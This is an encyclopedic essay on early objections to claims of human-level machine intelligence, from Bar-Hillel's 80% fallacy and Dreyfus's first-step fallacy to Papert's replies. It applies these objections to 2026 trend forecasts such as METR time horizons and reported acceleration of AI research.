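# Early objections to claims of human-level machine intelligence, and their return in later debates

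## The early claims and the people who disputed them

Human-level machine intelligence is a machine's ability to do the range of intellectual tasks that people can do, about as well as they do. Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field in the mid-1950s, and within a few years some of its founders publicly said that machines already thought, or that machines able to do any human work were a couple of decades away. Other people disputed this, including some who had written well-known programs. Many of these critics argued that a program which proved theorems in logic or played checkers gave little reason to expect an intelligent machine soon, though they did not call one impossible. This is an epistemic objection, meaning an objection that the evidence offered does not support the claim. Several early epistemic objections have returned in arguments about today's machines.

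Most of the early programs belong to symbolic AI, which was the main approach until the 1980s. In symbolic AI, a programmer writes explicit rules, and the program applies them to explicit symbols, such as the letters and connectives of a logical formula. A neural network instead consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure changes those strengths, example by example, until the outputs are mostly right, so nobody writes down the rule the network follows. The present debate is mostly about large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. A language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results, is called an AI agent.

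As of December 2026, the best of these models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Its abilities remain uneven. OpenAI reported that month, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed about 46 per cent without help.

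### The claims, 1950 to 1970

The earliest of the well-known forecasts came from the British mathematician Alan Turing. He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge puts written questions to a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) expected that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, some 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine of the day, would play the game so well that an average judge, given five minutes of questions, would pick out the machine correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. Turing called this a conjecture, and it covered only short conversations with average judges, leaving out most human work. Robin Gandy, a friend and fellow logician, later said that Turing had intended the paper, *Computing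 Machinery and Intelligence*, as "propaganda" more than as philosophy.

Five years later, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. It proposed a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in 1956, based on the conjecture that people could describe learning, and everything else that makes up intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues gave no date for achieving this, but they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of four problems: getting machines to use language, to form concepts, to solve problems then reserved for people, and to improve themselves. They thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", more than the speed and memory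 of computers.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell went much further on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon gave the speech, and Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published it as joint work. "There are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create," Simon told the audience, and "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would match the range to which people had applied their minds. Simon did not say how far off a visible future was. The dated part of the speech consists of four narrower predictions, all for the next ten years:

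1. A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
2. A digital computer would find and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music in which critics would recognise considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

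*1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes the speech at length, including its list of what computers could already do. One program learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, and another found proofs in logic. One computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several could play rudimentary chess, and one at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few", but he concluded that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged to people alone. He also concluded that computers could start on the problems that managers solve by judgment, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, where the goal is vague and no known procedure gives the answer. Psychologists and mathematicians criticised the speech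 heavily, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein.

The next year's claims concerned the perceptron, a neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing with Navy money at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. The July issue of the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) described the perceptron as the first non-biological system able to perceive, recognise and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", and called the concept "successfully demonstrated and proven". But the pilot model was still about a year from completion, and the demonstrations were simulations on an ordinary IBM computer. On 13 July the *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* reproduces.

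Rosenblatt (1958) used much the same language in the laboratory's own magazine that summer, but also gave figures. The figures are for a perceptron with 100 "association units" (the units that store what it has learned) for each of two responses, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles. In theory, it should respond correctly with probability 0.92 to a shape from the training set and 0.85 to a new one. These predictions assume that an experimenter forces the right response during training. Without an experimenter, Rosenblatt wrote, the version developed up to that point drifted into giving the same response to everything. Once the laboratory had built the machine, Rosenblatt pointed out that it could manage only the simplest pattern recognition and that its interest lay in its new principles.

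In his best-known sentence, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often quote it from the 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original documents for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, the year of *The New Science of Management Decision*, and finds it milder in context. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in work on rough ground, in face-to-face service and in some kinds of problem solving. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, likewise reads Simon as holding in 1960 that people and computers have fundamentally different strengths.

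This softens the forecast less than it seems to, because comparative advantage depends on relative cost. A manager who types faster than the secretary may still do better to leave the typing to the secretary. People could therefore keep their jobs in Simon's 1980 even if machines could do every one of them, as Simon wrote they would be able to.

Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A third statement attributed to him is the most quoted but the least reliable. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives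 good reasons to distrust the reporter, Brad Darrach, who called Turing "Ronald" and imagined the Stanford robot Shakey roaming the Moon for months, when by one historian's account it could barely get down a straight corridor. The 1967 statement is a safer example of Minsky's optimism.

The early claims of human-level machine intelligence were the views of a few prominent people. In a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, about 27 per cent expected computers to show adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42 per cent expected it to take more than fifty.

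### What the programs did

Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in logic. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes a test in which they loaded it with the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and gave it the first 52 theorems of the second chapter to prove in order. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. The program had four rules of inference. It tried to turn the theorem it had to prove into something already proved, and if that failed, it set up subproblems and worked on those.

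A program could in principle prove the same theorems by going through every possible proof, but the best such method the Logic Theorist's makers had devised would have needed hundreds or thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. The Logic Theorist was faster because it used heuristics, rules of thumb that let a program skip most of the possibilities. It also depended heavily on earlier results. It failed to prove one later theorem from the axioms alone, but found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes when the experimenters added a single helpful theorem.

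Its successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), separated the search method from the subject matter. GPS used means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces it. If that operation does not yet apply, the program sets a new subgoal of making it apply. In a trace printed in *General Problem Solver*, a short teaching summary, the program rewrites one logical formula into another through more than a dozen such goals, and drops one because it is no easier than a goal it already has. GPS also solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a small boat must carry both groups over a river without cannibals ever outnumbering missionaries on either bank.

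Newell and Simon regarded these programs as psychology as well as engineering, which explains their fourth prediction. The award citation printed with Newell and Simon (1976) calls them principal instigators of the idea that human cognition can be described as a symbol system.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, written at IBM, looked ahead through a tree of moves and replies, scored the positions at the ends of the branches on a set of measured features, and chose the move that led to the best score. Samuel later added a learning procedure. By 1955 the program played "a fairly interesting game", a description quoted in Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), and an improved version beat a former Connecticut champion. Although Dreyfus was hostile to the field, he called the early game programs perhaps its most impressive work.

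Machine translation began with the mechanical dictionary, a program that replaced parts of words, whole words or groups of words in a text with their counterparts in another language. The first one dates from 1954. Over the next ten years, according to Dreyfus, five United States government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research.

### The critics and their three kinds of objection

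Several critics worked in the field. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, researched machine translation before reporting on its prospects. Samuel denied that a program such as the checkers player had any intentions beyond those of the people who wrote and ran it. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's own sentences into questions, and he was alarmed by how readily users confided in it. Drew McDermott, a younger AI researcher, complained in 1976 about how his colleagues named and reported their work. Minsky and Seymour Papert, also at MIT, published a book in 1969 that proved limits on what simple perceptrons can compute. Minsky was therefore both a forecaster of general machine intelligence and a critic of one route to it. Claude Shannon, another Dartmouth proposer, said in 1961 that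 attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success".

Critics from outside AI research risked less by objecting and usually knew the programs less well. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published one of the first books against the field in 1961. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, the research institute where Newell and Shaw worked. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. The philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980.

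The critics raised different objections. Early translation programs had quickly solved many problems, and researchers concluded that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel thought this evidence was too weak, because the solved problems were "indeed many but just the simplest ones" and the few that remained were very hard. A program that translated ordinary text well would have met his objection.

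Taube argued that human-level machine intelligence was impossible, relying on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. By this theorem, any consistent logical system powerful enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. A computer that follows fixed rules has limits of this kind and therefore, on this argument, cannot equal a human mind. Turing had already replied in 1950 that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. Muehlhauser, reading Taube's book half a century later, found no response to Turing's point in the chapters he read.

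Weizenbaum came to think that the goal was wrong. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people ought not to hand certain tasks to computers, such as those of a judge or a psychotherapist, whether or not computers could do them, so showing that they could would not answer his objection. Turing had noticed how easily this kind of worry turns into a factual belief. He gave the name "Heads in the Sand" to the view that thinking machines would be so dreadful that one should hope and believe they cannot exist.

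Dreyfus combined two of the three kinds of argument. In the first part of the 1965 paper, he argues from evidence, reporting stalled progress in games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the last part, he argues that some human ways of handling information are beyond digital computers altogether. That conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often used "digital computer" to mean a computer running symbolic programs, and the paper leaves room for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only known prototype.

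In his Chinese room argument, Searle supposes that a program can write answers in Chinese that nobody can tell from a native speaker's. He argues that running the program is still not enough for understanding. If he is right, a better score in Turing's game would not show that a machine understands.

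## Inferring full success from first successes

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon had a logic program that had proved some textbook theorems and a chess program they were still debugging. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, they predicted that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give computers the problem-solving power needed to fulfil two of Simon's forecasts. Researchers who extrapolate this way solve the easy cases of a problem first, treat their speed on those cases as the rate of progress on the whole problem, and project that rate forward until it reaches the goal.

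Measuring early progress by the share of cases solved counts every case as equally hard. If the unsolved cases are harder, that share overstates how much of the work is done. The unsolved cases may also need a different method, and then people can't use progress with the old method to predict when the new one will arrive. Bar-Hillel showed in 1960 how the share of cases solved had misled people in machine translation. Dreyfus argued in 1965 that much of AI needed a different method altogether.

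### The 80% fallacy

Machine translation research grew quickly in the 1950s. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on it. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had 200 to 250 full-time workers worldwide and spent about $3 million a year. The programs turned Russian, German or French into rough English that an expert reader could often use. One group at Georgetown University claimed that fully automatic, high-quality translation from Russian, meaning translation as good as an experienced human translator's, was close.

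In an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel calculated how many ways an average twenty-word Russian sentence from a scientific article could be rendered in English. Many of the words have several possible English equivalents, and multiplying those numbers together gives a few tens of thousands of renderings, even ignoring word order. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three equivalents for each of the other four, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 renderings remain. If there were 50,000 to begin with, the program has eliminated 99.8 per cent of them, and it is easy to believe that only minor corrections are left to make.

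But the percentage depends on what one counts. The program has settled sixteen of the twenty words, so by that count it is 80 per cent of the way there. One can also count the yes-or-no choices needed to single out one rendering, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of renderings. The program has cut these from about 15.6 to 6.3, so by this count it is only 60 per cent of the way there. None of these figures measures effort, which one must know to forecast the finishing date.

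Bar-Hillel thought the last few ambiguous words would take far more effort than the rest. Programs chose between meanings mainly by using a specialised dictionary for the subject and checking the neighbouring words, and the remaining words were those on which both methods had failed. To understand "The box was in the pen", for example, a reader has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. He also thought that real programs did worse than the one in the example, leaving at least five or six words per sentence that no existing method could settle without a serious risk of a bad translation.

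Bar-Hillel took the name "80% fallacy" from Bull, Africa and Teichroew, who had written about a similar mistake. The fallacy is to assume that work continues at a steady rate, so that if the first 80 per cent of a job took four years, the rest will take one. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20 per cent to take many times the effort of the first 80, and a few per cent to be impossible.

The arithmetic supports the warning about effort, but it doesn't show that the last few per cent are unreachable. Bar-Hillel argued for that separately, from the knowledge a translator needs, and he thought this argument came close to proving that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Someone could reject that argument and still agree that the people at Georgetown were reading too much into their results.

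Bar-Hillel also objected to many groups' compromise of accepting smooth translations with, say, a 95 per cent chance of being right. A reader would have few clues to which sentences were wrong because the text was so smooth. He preferred a program that printed the alternatives it could not decide between and left the choice to a human editor.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Dreyfus thought the whole field showed the pattern Bar-Hillel had described in machine translation, "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". He looked for it in four areas.

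In 1956, a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner at chess on a reduced, six-by-six board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. In 1965, the only improvement Dreyfus could find was that machines could now play on a full-sized board, though they played badly.

In problem solving, the Logic Theorist and GPS had both done well early, but Newell admitted in 1962 that most of the problems of organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter's program proved theorems of school geometry in 1959. The next year he predicted that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but Dreyfus pointed out that they had not.

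Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, now called the outlook "grim" for anyone still hoping for fully automatic, high-quality translation. His laboratory dropped its work on Russian and turned to English syntax.

The fourth area, pattern recognition, fits less well because, as Dreyfus conceded, it had no simple early successes. Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognise hand-printed letters. Most relied on a programmer to choose which features of a letter to test, but one program, by Uhr and Vossler, generated its own. Dreyfus could still point to a failed forecast. In 1957 the translation researcher Erwin Reifler expected a device that could read a whole page at a glance in about two years, but in 1963 Oettinger still expected print readers to cope only with very uniform material, such as typewriting.

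Dreyfus's best-known objection is to the definition of "progress" given by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the standard anthology of early AI papers. They defined it as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. The climber is nearer the moon, and with taller trees he could keep setting records for years, but he will never get there by climbing. This is a stronger objection than Bar-Hillel's about the 80% fallacy. The machine translation researchers Bar-Hillel criticized had underestimated how long the last part would take, but Dreyfus doubted that AI researchers were on a path to their goal at all.

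The mistake later became known as the first-step fallacy. A 1982 *Fortune* article, quoted in Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), defined it as the belief that anyone who gets a simple system to work has already started on the way to a useful, intelligent machine. According to the article, the next step usually ran into trouble because of the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. In a 2012 paper, *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus credited the idea to Bar-Hillel and used it to argue against forecasts of a technological singularity, a point after which machines are supposed to improve themselves beyond human control.

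The comparison with the tree assumes that intelligence is discontinuous, so that the methods that work for the easy part are useless for the rest. Dreyfus's main evidence from the field itself was that progress had stalled. If it had not, he had much less reason to think that researchers were using methods that could take them no further.

### Papert's replies

Seymour Papert attacked this point in a long and often rude memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He asked how Dreyfus had measured progress and how much of it would refute him, neither of which Dreyfus had said. Papert added that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of the field's earliest work. Someone who reads mainly about the 1950s will naturally see a burst of success and then very little. By the time of the memo, Richard Greenblatt at MIT had written a much better chess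 program, which had beaten Dreyfus.

Papert also thought that a field can look stalled to outsiders because it is maturing. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, while many of the people working on supersonic airliners in 1968 could do neither. AI researchers had likewise moved from building complete programs to working on technical problems, and an outsider who judged each project by the intelligence of the finished machine would miss what they had achieved. Dreyfus had complained, for instance, that a computer with a mechanical hand and an electronic eye took minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that the experimenters had chosen a slow type of eye because programs for it were easier to write and change. They had cut the time by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's article was in press.

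Papert also complained that Dreyfus never considered the size of the computers. Even if the early programs had failed because their tasks were too much for the machines, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from what Papert called "the puny machines of the first decade". The early programs were also small, often written by one person, and probably full of bugs.

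The demand for a measure is reasonable, but Papert did not meet it either. He wrote that "there is no stagnation" and that anyone who watched the machines perform could see steady progress, and he supported this with a few examples. The argument from maturity has a different weakness, since members of any stalled field could use it. It explains why Dreyfus might have been wrong about stagnation but does not show that he was. None of this helps Simon, who had promised finished results by a fixed date.

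The argument from capacity has held up better, although capacity alone was not enough. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone sold from 2015, is about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704, the kind of computer that ran some of the early chess programs. The phone was not intelligent, but today's language models depend on far more computing than anyone had in 1968. Dreyfus had not allowed for the possibility that methods that fail on small machines might work on large ones.

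### How the early forecasts turned out

Dreyfus hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967, when Simon's ten years were up, to compare the predictions with reality. None of the four had come true by then.

| Simon's prediction for 1967 | Position in 1967 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | Greenblatt's program played creditable tournament chess | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997 |
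| A computer finds and proves an important new theorem | No clear case | William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s, in October 1996 |
| Critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | No clear case | In 1997 a concert audience took a piece by David Cope's program for real Bach |
| Most psychological theories take the form of programs, or of statements about them | Not met | Not met, if one reads it strictly |

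Some of these are matters of judgment. An audience is not a panel of critics, and people can disagree about whether the Robbins conjecture is important. The prediction about psychology is vague enough that a generous judge could pass it, since many psychologists did come to describe the mind as processing information. Enthusiasm can lead such judgments badly astray. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. It proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

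Simon's chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten, but it did come true. Dreyfus had put chess among the activities in which significant progress would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, yet Deep Blue was a digital computer that searched enormous numbers of positions. Winning at chess did not, however, lead to what early researchers had expected. According to Feigenbaum and McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. Deep Blue could only play chess, so as a step towards general intelligence it was much like Dreyfus's example of climbing a tree to reach the moon.

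Muehlhauser asked whether the failure of past forecasts justifies discounting present ones. He found that excitement about human-level machine intelligence peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how extreme it was. After about 1973, few experts discussed it as possible within the next few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. He thought Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms of the AI of the time were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

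One of the clearer examples of a slipping forecast in his review came from I. J. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker. In 1962 Good guessed that an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in 1994, give or take ten years.

Even so, the record is too limited to show that people who forecast human-level machine intelligence are always too optimistic. The collection Muehlhauser examined has 65 individual forecasts, and 46 of them come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992.

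Recent forecasts have also erred in the other direction, underestimating AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Williams 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). AI reached that score in July 2025.

### Today's trend lines

The best-known present trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person, and most of its tasks are in software. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2, from 2019, managed tasks that take a programmer about two seconds. GPT-5, from 2025, managed tasks of around three hours.

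METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised these estimates in January 2026. By its estimates, the horizon had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The starting year matters a great deal, because doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Projecting from there, the horizon would reach a person's working year of 2,000 hours in about four and a half years at the slower rate and about two years at the faster one.

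Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, made the more cautious projection in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. By March, Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test tasks were still too hard for the models.

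One statistical question about such a line is whether equal steps along it are equally hard, as Bar-Hillel asked about the renderings. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ surprisingly little in difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so part of the earlier growth was easy. This does not imply that growth is about to stop, because the best models are past that stretch and Fithian found a nearly steady relationship between task length and difficulty outside it.

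The human times may also be wrong. METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the figures to allow for such errors. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

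The research group Epoch AI tracks progress by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 the group reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of that trend.

The year's boldest extrapolation rests on an internal version of this index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic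 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that a doubling would require AI to speed up researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two, because they need computing power for experiments as well as ideas. Cotra estimated that the speedup would have to be four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times by now, because researchers use up the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. If the acceleration keeps compounding, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year.

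This differs from the argument Bar-Hillel criticised, because Cotra assumes that the remaining problems are harder and asks whether the effort put into them will grow faster than their difficulty. The AI researcher Tom Davidson is less sure that it will. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

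### When a trend supports a forecast

Many of today's sceptics do not share Dreyfus's doubt that AI is on a path to anything like human intelligence. Williams separates the question of which way AI is heading from the question of how fast and how far it will go. He is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their strongest arguments are only about speed and scale, and that the people who expect superintelligence are right about the direction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case for a slower pace in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy over decades, because organisations need time to restructure their work around a new technology and to make it safe where mistakes have serious consequences.

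Some of the people building AI expect human-level systems within a few years. The *Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. According to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance in November that what he calls "Minimal AGI" will exist before 2028. Hassabis and Legg know the technology as well as anyone, but so did Simon and Minsky, so forecasts like these need more support than the forecaster's standing.

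The trends provide some of that support. Simon had a handful of programs that did different things and no common scale for comparing them, so he had no rate of progress to project. METR has measured models over seven years, and new models have kept scoring on or above the trend line it first published. A forecast that next year's models will do longer software tasks than this year's is a modest extension of a long series, and it would be strange to call it a first-step fallacy.

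The step from software tasks to human-level machine intelligence is much larger. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks far more easily than on work where success is vague or slow to appear. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmark results are already misleading about ordinary work. He estimated from benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. He compared this with a figure of about twelve minutes, which he estimated from what OpenAI had reported about its own research.

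The gap is partly due to Naam's choice of an 80 per cent success rate. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks, so they look far more capable if the threshold is 50 per cent. But Naam's choice is reasonable if the aim is to replace a person's work, and it recalls Bar-Hillel's worry about translations that are right 95 per cent of the time. A machine that often succeeds at a long task but otherwise fails without warning still needs someone to check its work. A weakness of Naam's comparison is that he converted scores on the Epoch index into time horizons instead of using horizons that METR had measured.

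METR has begun to test work that calls for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results, published in November, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a report on them. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Kapoor welcomed METR's new tests and was not surprised by the results. The results show where models are weak today, but METR will have to repeat the tests on several generations of models before anyone can tell how quickly judgment is improving, or whether the rate is close to that for software.

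## Common sense, context and tacit knowledge

Bar-Hillel expected translation programs to keep failing on a few ambiguous words, however much work went into the rest. He thought people work out what those words mean using common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts and expectations they rely on without stating, and that nobody could write all of it down for a machine. Dreyfus extended the argument from translation to much of intelligent behaviour. Critics today often base it on tacit knowledge, the skill or know-how that people cannot fully put into words.

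### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's example was a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen," the story continues, and John is very happy. Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without thinking. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same, except by some arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

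Most people working on translation expected the surrounding words to settle such cases. The idea came from Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum to about two hundred acquaintances helped start the field. Weaver argued that seeing enough words on either side of an ambiguous word makes its meaning certain, since someone who has read the whole book has no doubt about the word in the middle. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers. The story does not mention the size of a toy box or a pen, but the reader already knows that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. No dictionary or program of the time gave a computer that knowledge.

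A second example shows why a program cannot choose a word's meaning just by checking which words are nearby. In "The pen was in the inkstand", the word "inkstand" correctly suggests a writing pen. "The inkstand was in the pen" has the same words, so the program would again choose the writing pen, this time wrongly.

When Bar-Hillel presented the argument to colleagues, they asked why one should not just give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end.

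The example of the chairs is a poor argument for impossibility. As Bar-Hillel himself said, people infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and he could imagine a machine doing the same. A program that stores the number eight and can compare numbers can derive the whole infinite list. His better point was that nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to make an inference when a person would. A reader of John's story thinks about the sizes of boxes and pens, not what they cost or who invented them.

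Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occur, and he was willing to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occur at all, a program that promises the quality of a human translator needs a human editor. That conclusion was sound in 1960. He had much less support for his claim that no "imaginable" program could handle such sentences, which rested mainly on the fact that nobody had yet thought of one.

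### Dreyfus on context, and Papert's reply

The psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had worked on pattern recognition by computer, made a related case in "The Imitation of Man by Machine", published in *Science* in January 1963. He listed three features of human thought that computer programs lacked: it develops over a long period starting in infancy, it never quite loses its connection with feelings, and it nearly always serves several motives at once. A chess program is designed only to play the game, while a human player may also want to impress the opponent or get home for dinner. Neisser was describing the programs of his day and those then planned, so a machine that developed over a long period would have met part of his objection.

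Dreyfus tried to show in 1965 that the trouble was permanent. He argued that a digital computer needs definite, separate pieces of information, and that the information in everyday life does not come in that form. He thought a programmer who tried to force it to fit would run into three problems.

One problem is the number of facts that might matter. A machine that bets on horse races could do fairly well, perhaps better than the average handicapper, using each horse's age, jockey and past results. But a race might depend on a horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a recent quarrel between jockey and owner. A machine that checked every such possibility would never finish working out a single race, and one that left some out would sometimes miss the fact that decides the result. Picking extra facts at random does not help, because the machine would need a list to pick from, and nobody can complete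 that list outside a closed system like chess. Dreyfus thought that people keep these possibilities at the edge of awareness without examining them one by one.

A programmer might therefore write a second program to choose the relevant facts for the first. But the second program also needs a way to tell what is essential, which calls for a third, and so on until the programmer makes the choice. Dreyfus argued that people choose according to their needs, and that a need may begin as a vague feeling that something is wrong and become definite only when they discover what relieves it.

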